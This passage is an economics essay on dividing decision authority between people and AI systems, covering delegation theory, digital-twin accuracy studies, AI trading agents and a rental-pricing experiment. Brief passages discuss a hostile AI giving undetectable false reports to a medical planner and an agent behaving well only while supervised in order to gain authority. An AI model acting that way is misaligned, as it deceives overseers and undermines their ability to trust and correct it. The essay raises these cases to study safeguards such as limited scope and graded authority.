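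A learned system could change this result by raising *h*. If head office's chance of finding the best supplier rises to 0.9, keeping the decision is worth at least £90 and delegating it is worth less than £90, however hard the manager works. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect a boss to keep the decisions she already knows a lot about. This fits the evidence from the American factories, where headquarters delegated less when it had predictive analytics. Aghion and Tirole also note that companies often let divisions handle manufacturing and purchasing but keep control of advertising and bargaining with unions, which affect the rest of the firm.

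Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, apply this reasoning to a choice between a person and an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the employer wants, but the employer may need the person to put effort into learning about the options. An employer who wants that effort is more likely to give the person authority and to invest less in making the AI reliable, and may even adopt an AI that could be biased. A less reliable AI can therefore be the better choice for the employer when it is used alongside a person.

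Software with no formal authority can also gain real authority. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that this can happen when a system proposes the options and frames the trade-offs, even if managers still sign off. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, show how much recommendations alone could influence decisions. In one of their examples, a loan manager underweights high probabilities, so he treats an 80 per cent chance of repayment as if it were 67 per cent. An algorithm that has learned this habit reports 94 per cent instead, and he acts as if the chance were 80. Their calculation assumes that he knows nothing the algorithm doesn't. If he realises that the algorithm is adjusting its reports and responds strategically, it can convey only a rough range.

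### Delegating to somebody who knows more but wants something else

The economist Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that head office can do better by letting the manager decide than by asking her what she knows and making the decision itself, even when it knows that she is biased. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) explain in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* that this result holds if her bias is not too large compared with head office's uncertainty.

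To see why, suppose the right number of bottles for Friday is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only the manager knows the number, and she always wants 10 more than the chain does. If head office believed her reports, she would add 10 to each. Head office expects this and discounts what she says, so she has a reason to add more. The most she can credibly tell head office is whether the number is above or below 30, and head office then orders 65 if it is above and 15 if it is below. When the right number is exactly 30, she wants 40, which is equally far from both orders, so she gains nothing by lying.

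The average squared error is about 308 with this kind of communication, compared with 833 if head office ignored her and always ordered 50. If she places the order herself, she is always off by 10 bottles, so the squared error is 100. Her bias therefore does less damage when she places the order than when she reports to head office, which has reason to doubt what she says.

Partial control can do better still. If head office lets her order anything up to 90 bottles, the error falls to about 87, because the cap stops her excess on the busiest days. The cap matters more when she is more biased. If she wants 30 bottles too many, full control produces an error of 900, which is worse than ignoring her, but a cap of 70 reduces the error to 540. Bengt Holmström's 1978 theory of delegation has the same pattern. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025) summarises it as saying that the agent should get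 more discretion as his preferences come closer to the principal's.

The example also suggests that limits on the manager's changes should depend on their direction. If she is known to over-order, head office needs to limit how far she can raise the software's order but has little reason to limit how far she can cut it. A rule that lets her change the order by a fifth in either direction ignores this difference.

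Dessein's result can fail if head office doesn't know when its interests and the manager's conflict. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested such a case in a laboratory. Only the participants playing workers knew which of three projects was best. In three of the four possible situations, manager and worker wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. A manager could choose a project after hearing from the worker, or let the worker choose from all or some of the projects. In theory, a manager who delegates should let the worker choose from all three projects if their interests agree more than 70 per cent of the time, and from two if they agree between about 52 and 70 per cent of the time. Below that, she should allow only one project.

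Managers who delegated imposed tighter limits as conflict became more likely, but the likelihood of conflict had no clear effect on whether they delegated. Many kept the decision and relied on workers' messages. This worked better than the simplest versions of the theory predict, because workers distorted their messages mainly when their interests conflicted with the manager's, and otherwise almost always told the truth. Asking the manager about Friday may therefore be more useful than the bottle calculation implies, as long as she and head office usually want the same thing.

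### How adding a second decider can make things worse

Sharing a decision can also produce worse results than leaving it to either party. Xu proves this for yes-or-no decisions, and the following invented figures illustrate the proof. A bank earns £200 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £300 on a default, so it wants to lend to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 60 per cent. Its loan officer dreads defaults and lends only above 80 per cent, so they disagree about applicants between 60 and 80 per cent.

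The officer meets every applicant, and 70 per cent of them would repay. Half of the meetings go well, and 90 per cent of those applicants would repay, compared with 50 per cent of the others. Neither figure lies between 60 and 80 per cent, so despite his bias he makes the same choices the bank would make with his information. The bank earns £75 per applicant.

The bank then buys an algorithm that correctly gives a third of applicants a 50 per cent chance of repaying and the rest an 80 per cent chance. Assume its ratings are unrelated to how the meetings go, both among applicants who would repay and among those who wouldn't. Even a good meeting with a lower-rated applicant raises the officer's estimate to only 79 per cent, and a bad meeting with a higher-rated one lowers it to 63 per cent. He refuses both applicants, although the bank would want to lend to them.

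| Who decides | Bank's profit per applicant |
|---|---|
| Nobody (the bank lends to all) | £50 |
| The officer, without the algorithm | £75 |
| The algorithm alone | £67 |
| The officer, always seeing the rating | £62 |
| The algorithm for high ratings and the officer for low ones, with the low rating blurred | £80 |

The officer and the algorithm together do worse than either does alone. The bank could raise its earnings from £62 to £67 by automatically accepting everyone with a high rating, but that is still less than it earned before it had the algorithm.

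Xu's remedy is to make the algorithm's lower rating less informative. If the bank moves about one applicant in ninety from the higher group to the lower one, applicants with the lower rating have a 51 per cent chance of repaying. After a good meeting, the officer now puts that chance just above 80 per cent, so he lends. The bank accepts the whole higher group, leaves the lower group to him and earns £80.

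A better-informed officer can also be worse for the bank. Suppose the bank requires him to decide on applicants with an 85 per cent rating. If he learned nothing from meeting them, he would lend to them all, as the bank wants. If a bad meeting lowers his estimate to 75 per cent, he refuses loans the bank wants to make. His refusals help the bank only when the meetings are informative enough to lower his estimate below 60 per cent. The bank avoids this problem if it is free to decide without him.

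Xu therefore criticises rules that always require a human decision, and interprets the human oversight article of the European Union's AI Act as one of them. That is a strong reading, because oversight can also mean a power to stop the system, and a legislature may want somebody to be accountable even if decisions become less accurate. The proofs also show only that such harm can occur when aims differ and the agent's information is imperfect, not how often it does, and the bank's figures are deliberately close to the officer's threshold. But there is also empirical evidence of the problem. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

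### Sorting the cases

A deferral rule avoids some of these problems by specifying in advance which cases the model decides and which a person decides. Xu describes one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of child maltreatment. The system automatically accepts cases above a certain score for follow-up, and a social worker who can see the score decides the others. Such a rule makes sense if the social worker's information would rarely change the right decision in the highest-scoring cases.

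The rule should also affect how engineers train the model. Suppose that nine Fridays in ten need 100 bottles of cold drinks, and the tenth needs 200 because of a local event that only the manager knows about. A model trained on every Friday minimises its average squared error by ordering 110, which is 10 too many on an ordinary Friday. If the manager takes over the event days, the engineers can train the model on ordinary Fridays only, and it will order 100. That model would do worse than the old one if it worked alone. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) treats choosing which categories of case to give the model and fitting the model to them as a single problem, with the aim of minimising the total squared loss of person and model.

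The bottle example assumes that the model has the right objective. Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2025) considers an AI whose objective may be to help or to harm, when nobody can tell which. A medical planner knows that a risky treatment works for 40 per cent of patients. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the treatment works and −1 if it doesn't, and not treating is worth 0. Without further information the planner treats nobody and gets 0. The planner then lets the AI use a new characteristic that divides the patients into two groups, containing 40 and 60 per cent of them. Suppose the treatment works for everyone in the smaller group and nobody in the larger one. An honest AI reports this, and the planner treats the smaller group and gains an average of 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI reports instead that the treatment works for two-thirds of the larger group and nobody in the smaller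 one. This matches the known total of 40 per cent, so the planner can't detect the lie, treats the larger group and loses an average of 0.6 per patient.

The planner can limit the damage by limiting how many patients the AI can affect. If only a quarter of patients need treatment and the AI may use only a characteristic that singles out 1 per cent of all patients, it can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1 per cent. The same limit means that an AI that shares the planner's objective can help only that 1 per cent. A supermarket chain could similarly let new software order a few products before it handles the whole shop. Fudenberg and Liang's worst case is extreme, since their hostile AI has complete knowledge and an objective opposite to the planner's, but the limit works even if nobody knows the AI's objective.

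Software can also select the facts and leave the decision to the person. Guo and Spiess study algorithms that highlight a few features of each case instead of making a recommendation. They used data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul and simulated a decision-maker who takes the highlighted facts at face value. Choosing up to ten facts to suit each home cut the loss by more than half compared with always showing the same ones. It also did better than showing all 43 facts, because in their model some true information misleads more than it helps. The shop manager might do better with a note that a heatwave is coming and the rival shop is closed than with a suggested order or a full page of statistics. However, the simulated person has the same aims as the software and no private information, so these results offer little guidance on how to handle a biased manager.

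### Changing the division over time

Any fixed division of authority can go out of date. In the crate illustration, the manager should take over the sandwiches when *T* rises from 0 to 1, even though nobody has changed the software. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an AI agent's authority can likewise become inappropriate even if the agent stays the same, and that this authority must be able to fall as well as rise.

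Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats authority as a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1:

decision carried out = *w* × AI's recommendation + (1 − *w*) × reference decision.

The reference decision comes from a process that the organisation has validated independently. At each step the organisation updates its beliefs about current conditions and chooses *w* again. In making that choice, it subtracts a penalty equal to *w* times a quantity that grows with its uncertainty, with how abruptly its beliefs are changing and with the losses it might suffer. The penalty for uncertainty is therefore small when the AI has little authority. The AI's stated confidence is only one input, and the organisation checks it against the AI's record.

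A weight between 0 and 1 can be better than either extreme. In the first row of the crate table, suppose the model's objective makes it order one crate too few, while the manager orders one too many. Averaging their orders cancels these two errors and reduces the random ones, so the loss is about 1.4, compared with 3.5 for the model and 4 for the manager. If both order one crate too many, the loss is about 2.4. These figures assume that the manager's random errors are unrelated to the model's and that she doesn't change her order because she knows about the averaging. If she expects the chain to halve any increase she requests, she may ask for twice the increase she wants.

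Dixon compared the method with five simpler rules in simulations. One of these, which pulls decisions back towards the reference, did best when the AI was persistently poor, while Dixon's method did best when the AI was fragile, improving or consistently good. The test favoured his method somewhat, because it scored the rules by the same objective the method is designed to maximise. Still, the results suggest that a chain gains most from adjusting authority when the quality of its software is changing, and that a simple rule may be enough when it isn't.

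*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) describes an even simpler method, in which someone facing repeated decisions tries both acting herself and delegating, and gradually favours whichever has worked better. In early simulations, this method settled on the best choice. A chain could use it for bread orders, where a mistake means a few loaves too many or too few, but trial and error is less suitable when a single mistake could be disastrous.

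Other schemes give authority in steps. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes setting an AI agent's autonomy separately for each skill. The agent starts by only observing, and needs evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation to reach the higher levels. If quality falls, the system lowers its level automatically. In a supermarket, software might order milk by itself but still need approval for sandwiches, and a run of bad milk orders would automatically end its authority over milk. Making authority harder to gain than to lose is sensible if granting it late only reduces efficiency somewhat, while removing it late lets errors accumulate.

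*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. It would match human intervention to an action's risk and reversibility, because people can't approve every step of a long task. But rewarding good behaviour with more authority gives a capable agent a reason to behave well while someone is checking. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) notes that current monitoring may determine later permissions, and that an agent's present behaviour may affect its later opportunities. A good record under close supervision is therefore weaker evidence of how the agent will behave when supervised less.

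Schemes that hand authority back in a crisis also need somebody able to use it well. A manager who hasn't ordered sandwiches for two years may have stopped asking customers about their plans, since she could do nothing with the answers. Her *L* would then be higher than when the chain last measured it, and the comparison that once favoured her might no longer do so. The chain could keep her in practice by leaving some orders to her even while the software does slightly better.

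## Can models learn what individuals know and want?

In the crate comparison, the choice between the manager and the model depended partly on *k*, the share of local variation that the model can learn from its data. Nobody has measured *k* for a sandwich order, but researchers have run similar tests. They give a model some facts about a person, a market or a workplace and check how well it infers the rest. Most of these tests concern private knowledge, such as what a particular person wants. A few also bear on public knowledge, which a model can read as easily as anyone else, and on tacit knowledge.

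### Predicting a person's answers

In the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest held before language models were widespread, 160 teams of researchers trained machine learning models on years of data about families with unmarried parents and predicted what would later happen to them. The Regulatory Review quotes Sunstein's verdict that the models did "only slightly better" than chance. In their 2020 results, the organisers, led by the sociologist Matthew Salganik, had set a harder test by comparing the entries with a simple statistical model that used four facts about each family. The best entries beat that model only slightly, so the thousands of other recorded facts had added very little.

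A family may not foresee its own eviction, so the contest doesn't show whether models can match people's knowledge of themselves. Opinions and tastes are a better test. Several groups have built "digital twins", language models that are given a long record of what one person has said and then used to predict that person's answers to new questions.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 American adults. The current version of their study uses Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke to each person for about two hours about their life and views. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and played economic games for real money. Each twin then predicted its person's survey answers without seeing those answers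 or any questions that closely overlapped with them. Two weeks later the participants took the survey again, and 79.5 per cent of their answers were the same.

Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by this retest score, because nobody can be expected to predict a person better than she predicts herself. They call the result normalised accuracy. A score of 1.0 means that the twin matches the person's answers as well as she matches them herself two weeks later (*Synthetic Personalities*, 2026). But a twin can score well above zero without knowing anything about the person. Giving the most common answer to every question would have been right 59.3 per cent of the time in Park and colleagues' sample, which normalises to 0.75. The last column of the table corrects for this by counting only the improvement over always giving the most common answer.

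| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers | Normalised accuracy | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The same, plus training on other people's answers | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

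Knowing someone's age, sex, race and politics barely helped to predict their answers, but two hours of conversation closed half the gap. Some of this improvement was simple retrieval, since the interviews directly stated the answer to about one question in ten. For about four in ten, the model could reason from what the person had said. If someone was a full-time student, for example, they probably had no supervisor at work. The twins still got 67.1 per cent right when Park and colleagues removed four-fifths of each transcript, so much of the conversation was unnecessary.

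The twins were much less accurate at predicting choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed twins had an average error of 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everybody would have given an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games. The twins' choices were too close to those of a textbook player who maximises earnings. What people said about themselves had helped to predict their other answers, but it did not help to predict how they would divide real money.

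### The average customer and the particular customer

Suppose that 60 of a hundred commuters want a cheese sandwich and 40 want ham. A model that predicts these totals correctly but assigns the sandwiches to people at random will be right for only about 52 of them, yet the shop can still use the totals to order the right number of each. A bank deciding on loans, however, has to know which applicants will repay.

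Most evidence for digital twins concerns averages. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, also tested how well twins match individuals. They gave each twin one person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job. They scored accuracy as one minus the average error, measured as a share of the answer scale.

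| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (the model's usual answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers did not significantly improve accuracy over the demographic facts. They did improve the correlation, which measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers, but it was still weak at 0.20. Predictions can get this order right without being more accurate. If two people rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7, predictions of 3 and 5 put them in the right order, but are no closer than predicting 3 for both. The twins' averages were not especially accurate either. Their average answer to a question was typically about as far from the true average as one would expect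 from asking ten people, which a shop manager could easily do.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compares the twins with a predictor that gives everyone the average answer to each question, a comparison earlier studies had left out. The average did better in all four public datasets it tested, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. One dataset contained the twins of 2,058 Americans that had become well known for a normalised accuracy of about 0.88. By the paper's calculation, those twins score 0.89 and the average answer scores 0.93.

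Ahn and colleagues then looked only at how far each person's answers differed from the average. In the dataset where people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, 61 per cent of the variance in these differences was stable, and the rest was noise that no model could predict. A small part of the stable variance came from some people's tendency to answer high or low on everything. Most was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent.

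Richer records and other models helped only a little. Training the models further on human answers made the spread of their predictions more realistic in one dataset, but made them worse at distinguishing between people in both datasets where Ahn and colleagues could check. But the records held more information than the language models extracted. In one dataset, a simple regression that could also learn from other participants' answers to the question explained 9.0 per cent of the variance in the departures, compared with 4.4 per cent for the best twin. A supermarket chain has data of that kind, because it records what thousands of other customers bought.

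These results seem to conflict with Park and colleagues', whose twins easily beat guessing the most common answer. Newer models may explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it. Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model, got 69.0 per cent right on Park and colleagues' test using the same interviews and surveys, without further training. How closely the record relates to the question seems to matter more. Park and colleagues' twins predicted some social attitudes from many others. Ahn and colleagues' twins also did far better on questions about support for policies than on the remaining questions, where they recovered almost nothing.

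Two more 2026 studies agree that models reproduce averages more easily than individual differences. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that twins could reproduce average effects but revealed little about which individuals differed from them. Newer models and fuller records did not reliably reduce the number of people researchers needed to question. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), models answering personality questionnaires often gave answers close to what is typical of people in general, and GPT-4 was only a limited exception.

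So a model can infer private knowledge closely related to something already on record. It is poor at inferring tastes unrelated to anything in the record, and a more detailed general profile hardly helps.

### Asking instead of guessing

If an earlier answer to the same question is so much more useful than a profile, a centre may do better to ask people directly. But there can be too many questions to ask. A student choosing five courses from a list of 25 has 53,130 possible sets, more than any university could ask her to rate. Asking her to rate each course separately may not be enough, because how much she values one course may depend on which others she gets.

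Preference elicitation is the problem of finding out enough about what people want. In the machine-learning version, a program asks each person a few questions, fits a model to the answers and uses the model to estimate the value of the sets it has not asked about. It then chooses further questions that should help it find a good allocation, and stops long before it has a complete record of everyone's preferences.

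Language models let people answer in their own words. If five of the 25 courses meet at nine in the morning, a student who writes "nothing before ten" rules out 37,626 sets. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) applies this idea to course allocation and finds that the best existing methods can use such statements. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for auctions in which people bid on combinations of goods. A language model questions each bidder and then represents the bidder in the auction. In a simulated test, the paper's best design reached a roughly efficient result with a fifth of the questions a classical method needed.

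These methods weaken the claim that people have too much private knowledge to send to a centre, because the centre needs only the part that could change its decision. But people still have to supply that part, and they cannot report a wish for a product they have not yet imagined. The professor who asks for a small class on an old subject can also mislead a centre that uses a language model as easily as one that uses a spreadsheet.

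### Pooling what several agents know

Hayek proposed leaving knowledge with the individuals who have it and letting prices convey what others need to know. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested whether AI agents can use prices in this way. Three agents trade a share that pays 1 if a company's profits pass a target and 0 if they don't. Whether profits pass the target depends on three facts, such as whether sales in country A exceeded a million, and each fact is equally likely to be Yes or No. No agent knows all three, but together they always know enough to work out what the share will pay.

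In the easy version, each agent knows one fact, and the share pays if at least two are Yes. The first agent knows that his is Yes, so he trades until the price is 0.75. The second can infer from this price that the first agent's fact is Yes. His own is also Yes, so he raises the price to 1.

The hardest version is based on an old logic puzzle. Each agent knows the other two agents' facts but not his own, and the share pays only if exactly two facts are Yes. All three are Yes, so the share is worthless. The first agent sees two Yeses, can't tell whether there is a third, and sets the price at 0.5. If he had seen two Noes, he would have set it at 0, so the others learn that at least one of the second and third facts is Yes. The second agent also sees two Yeses and leaves the price alone. If he had seen that the third fact was No, he would have realised that his own must be Yes, and he could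 have moved the price to 0 or 1. Because the price did not move, the third agent should conclude that his own fact is Yes and sell until the price is 0.

| Version | Share pays if | Prices set by perfect reasoners | Typical probability given to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two facts are Yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | almost 1 |
| Medium | all three are Yes (one is No) | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | almost 1 |
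| Hard | all three are Yes (and they are) | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | exactly two are Yes (all three are) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

The last column gives medians from 1,772 markets that Galanis ran in January 2026 with eight models, most of them small. Letting the agents post comments didn't help. They could have told each other the facts, but usually left out much of their private reasoning. In April he tried GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest, where they mostly replaced confident mistakes with prices near 0.5.

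Human markets also pool information poorly. Galanis cites an analysis of 664 experimental markets in which prices reflected less than half of the traders' private information, and most people struggle to reason more than two steps about what others know. A single program with all three facts would get every version right immediately. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on AI traders to pool scattered facts, but it does not show whether a centre could obtain those facts.

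People do better than AI agents in a simpler kind of market. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith gave each buyer a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum, then let them call out offers. Prices settled near the level at which supply equals demand. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 22 AI traders. By the fifth round, prices typically differed from the predicted $2 by 3.5 per cent among Smith's human traders, 12 per cent with GPT-5.4 mini, 16 per cent with GPT-5.4 and 28 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In that round, GPT-5.4 mini achieved 91 per cent of the possible gains from trade, but the larger GPT-5.4 only 67 per cent, because its traders kept improving their offers by a cent and often never closed a deal. The comparison uses a single series of human results, so the exact gap is uncertain.

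The GPT-5.4 traders failed because they bargained hard, and more information can make that problem worse. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) ran small auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price. Claude Opus 5.5 traders achieved 95 per cent of the possible gains when they knew only how the others ranked, but 64 per cent when they knew everybody's exact values, because they demanded too much and lost worthwhile trades. In a separate game of exchanging goods, disclosure raised the gains of Claude Sonnet 5 from 72 to 86 per cent. But sharing private knowledge is not enough when the recipients have conflicting aims.

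When agents share the same aim, one agent with all the information usually does better than several that have to share it by talking. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents parts of the information needed for a joint task, such as planning a menu when each knows only some of the ingredients and the guests' tastes. A central agent with all the information scored higher than the group in 35 of 42 comparisons across seven models. With GPT-5.1, the difference was small when the tastes were given as numbers (97 points against 96) but large when they were described in words (91 against 56).

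The seven exceptions all came from a task in which a leader assigned jobs to a team. On that task, GPT-4.1 mini with a calculator and a planning tool scored 68 points as a team and 45 as a central agent, possibly because conversation let the agents correct errors. The study used models without their extended reasoning, so the performance of newer systems may drop less when agents have to communicate. It also gave the central agent complete information without requiring it to gather any, an advantage Hayek said a planner would not have.

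Local agents can also keep their own preferences and report them to a central matching rule. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) found that such rules generally gave more efficient and stable results than free negotiation when AI agents matched workers to jobs or pupils to schools. The agents also reported their preferences truthfully much more often than human subjects had under comparable rules. That would reduce misreporting, provided that people tell their agents the truth and don't instruct them to lie.

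### Public facts and unwritten skills

Models do much better when the relevant knowledge is public. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI bots with professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by about 20 points.

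Published research may have shaped the twins' answers too. In a well-known experiment on default options, they showed a strong tendency to keep the preselected option, as people do, but they did not show it in a new experiment on the same tendency. Peng and colleagues think the twins' earlier answers probably reflected published accounts of the older experiment. A model can therefore look reliable on familiar questions about people and still fail on a new one. It also could not learn about the sports day behind the shop from any amount of text.

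Tacit knowledge is harder to test because nobody has written it down in full. Park and colleagues touched on one part of it, the clues in how a person speaks. They had a language model reduce each interview to bullet points, which kept the facts but removed the person's own wording. The twins' accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent, so the wording had added little.

But the twins worked from written transcripts, which leave out posture and tone of voice. The bank manager who senses that something is wrong may be responding to those cues. The studies also didn't test practical skills, such as judging a melon by touch. They therefore don't show how much tacit knowledge a model could learn from examples.

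### Why a simulated planner beat a simulated market

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* reports a simulation from June 2026 that compares central planning with a market. A program generates imaginary economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms, then tests how well a planner and a market each meet the demand. A scoring program combines eleven kinds of failure, including unmet needs, inequality and pollution, into a single loss. Over ten economies, the planner's average loss was 0.10 and the market's was 0.31, but the paper explains why these figures are not evidence that planning works better.

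The planner has the production matrix, a table of how much each sector needs from every other. If demand for bread rises, the planner can calculate how much more flour and electricity the bakers will need. The market's firms don't use the table. They choose their output based on prices, costs and their own resources, and they don't buy inputs. This gives them one advantage, since a baker can make bread without flour, but it also means that the planner and the market are solving different problems.

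In the economy that the paper examines, the market also had no firm in 61 of the 150 sectors, or 41 per cent. The program assigns each of the 140 firms to a sector at random, so the chance that a given sector gets none is (149/150)¹⁴⁰, or about 39 per cent. Some informal supply reaches the empty sectors, but no new firm can enter them, however high the price. In a real market, a new firm could enter to meet the demand. The planner, meanwhile, sets a production target for every sector without having to found any firms.

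The scoring favours the planner too. The program sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero before the simulation starts, so the planner cannot lose on that measure. The planner also has a rule that raises the supply of essential goods towards at least 94 per cent of demand where capacity allows. The market has no equivalent, such as emergency reserves or public purchasing, and the score gives extra weight to shortages of essentials.

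A subtler fault is that the score counts all output as supply for households, including what industry needs. Suppose households want 100 units of electricity and industry needs another 60 to make everything else. If the planner produces 120, somebody will go short, but the scoring program compares the 120 with the households' 100 and records no shortage.

None of this would matter much for the dispute about knowledge if the planner had to discover what local people know, but the program gives it a summary of each region's hidden local information. The planner uses this summary to correct its estimate of demand, which is wrong by about 3 per cent. In a separate test, exaggerating one's needs isn't worthwhile, but the audit starts with a rough measure of each true need, and the programmer has set heavy penalties for departing from it.

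The planner also won in each of 100 more economies, but they all had the same faults. A fairer simulation would make both sides obtain real inputs, let firms enter empty sectors at a cost, and start each household and firm with only its own knowledge. Even then, the programmer would have to assume how much of that knowledge people can and will report. The result would depend heavily on that assumption, and only evidence from real people and organisations can show whether it is realistic.

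## What happened when models took over local decisions

Car owners on a vehicle-rental platform set their own rental prices until the platform built software to do it for them. *The Limits of Centralized Pricing in Online Marketplaces* (Filippas, Jagabathula and Sundararajan, 2021) reports an experiment in which the platform took control of prices from some owners, chosen at random, and left it with others.

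### The rental experiment

The platform had reason to think that owners priced their cars badly. About 65 per cent of cars were rented for less than 30 per cent of the time they were on offer, and about 70 per cent of owners changed their price at most once a month. A price that changes so rarely will sometimes be wrong, because demand on a Saturday differs from demand on a Tuesday. The software combined owners' past prices with data on supply and demand across the market, and varied each car's price over the week to maximise revenue. The platform takes a percentage of every rental, so it earns more when revenue rises.

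The trial covered 1,218 owners in one of the platform's largest markets and lasted about two months. Roughly 73 per cent kept full control of their prices, 13.5 per cent lost it entirely, and 13.5 per cent had partial control, using a slider to raise or lower the platform's price by up to 30 per cent. In the table, the first three rows cover all the owners, and the others cover only those who stayed to the end.

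| Average result | Owner sets price | Platform sets price | Platform sets price, owner can adjust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who left | 8.9% | 39.4% | 23.9% |
| Time the car was on offer | 61.2% | 42.3% | 49.0% |
| Bookings cancelled by the owner | 17.1% | 36.9% | 29.7% |
| Revenue per owner | $839 | $1,286 (+53.2%) | $1,271 (+51.4%) |
| Hours rented | 140 | 329 (+135%) | 280 (+100%) |
| Revenue per rented hour | $6.28 | $4.63 (−26.2%) | $5.47 (−12.9%) |

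Full central control raised the share of owners who left by 30.5 percentage points, cut availability by 18.9 points and raised cancellations by 19.8 points. The paper's introduction gives these figures as percentages, which makes the effect on owners leaving look far smaller than it was. A 30.5 per cent rise from 8.9 per cent would bring the share to only 11.6 per cent, but it more than quadrupled.

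The cancellation figures overstate how much the remaining owners cancelled, because Filippas and colleagues count an owner who leaves as cancelling everything from then on. Among owners who stayed, full control raised cancellations by only 6.9 points, and partial control by 1.5, which could be chance. In both groups, the owners who stayed cut their cars' availability by about 7 points. Partial control seems to have kept more cars on offer mainly because fewer owners left. However, comparing only the owners who stayed is less reliable than comparing the original groups, because the most dissatisfied owners had already gone.

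Revenue rose by almost the same amount under full and partial central control, so letting owners adjust the price cost the platform very little during the trial. It might have gained the platform a lot afterwards. A rough calculation assumes that owners who leave bring in nothing more, that nobody replaces them, and that those who stay keep earning what they earned in the trial. On those assumptions, 100 original owners would bring in about $76,500 over two months if they set their own prices, $77,900 under full central control and $96,700 under partial control. Exits would cancel nearly all the gain from full control. The remaining owners would probably pick up some of the leavers' bookings, but the calculation helps to explain why the platform had made exits its main measure of success. The platform had planned to introduce full central pricing but chose partial control instead.

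### How a wrong objective and missing costs combined

Owners were leaving a system that brought them more money, but revenue was only part of what mattered to them. Every rental also added wear to the car, and somebody had to screen the renter, answer questions, and inspect and clean the vehicle afterwards. The software's objective was revenue, so it did not account for this wear and work. It also had no data on them, so a better objective alone would not have been enough.

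Filippas and colleagues could not observe the costs either, but they could measure revenue per mile, which reflects the driving involved, and revenue per rental, which reflects the handling. Under full control, revenue per mile fell by 36.1 per cent, from $1.23 to $0.78, and revenue per rental fell by 15 per cent, from about $79 to $68. Under partial control, revenue per mile fell by 23.3 per cent, and revenue per rental barely changed.

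These averages imply that a typical car under full control brought in $447 more than one whose owner set the price, but was driven about 960 more miles over eight or nine more rentals. Filippas and colleagues cite an estimate that running a car typically costs 30 cents a mile. At that rate the extra driving costs $287, which leaves $160, or about $19 for each extra rental. An owner who can hand over and clean a car for less than that gains from the arrangement, but one with an expensive car or little free time does not. The figures are approximate because they divide one average by another, but they show how the same pricing software could benefit some owners and cause others to leave.

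The owners with partial control behaved as if their costs differed in this way. At the end of the trial, 54.6 per cent had kept the platform's price, 41.8 per cent had raised it, including 18.3 per cent who had raised it by more than a fifth, and only 3.6 per cent had lowered it. So more than half accepted a price from software that had no information about their costs, perhaps because the price was close enough or because they had never thought much about pricing.

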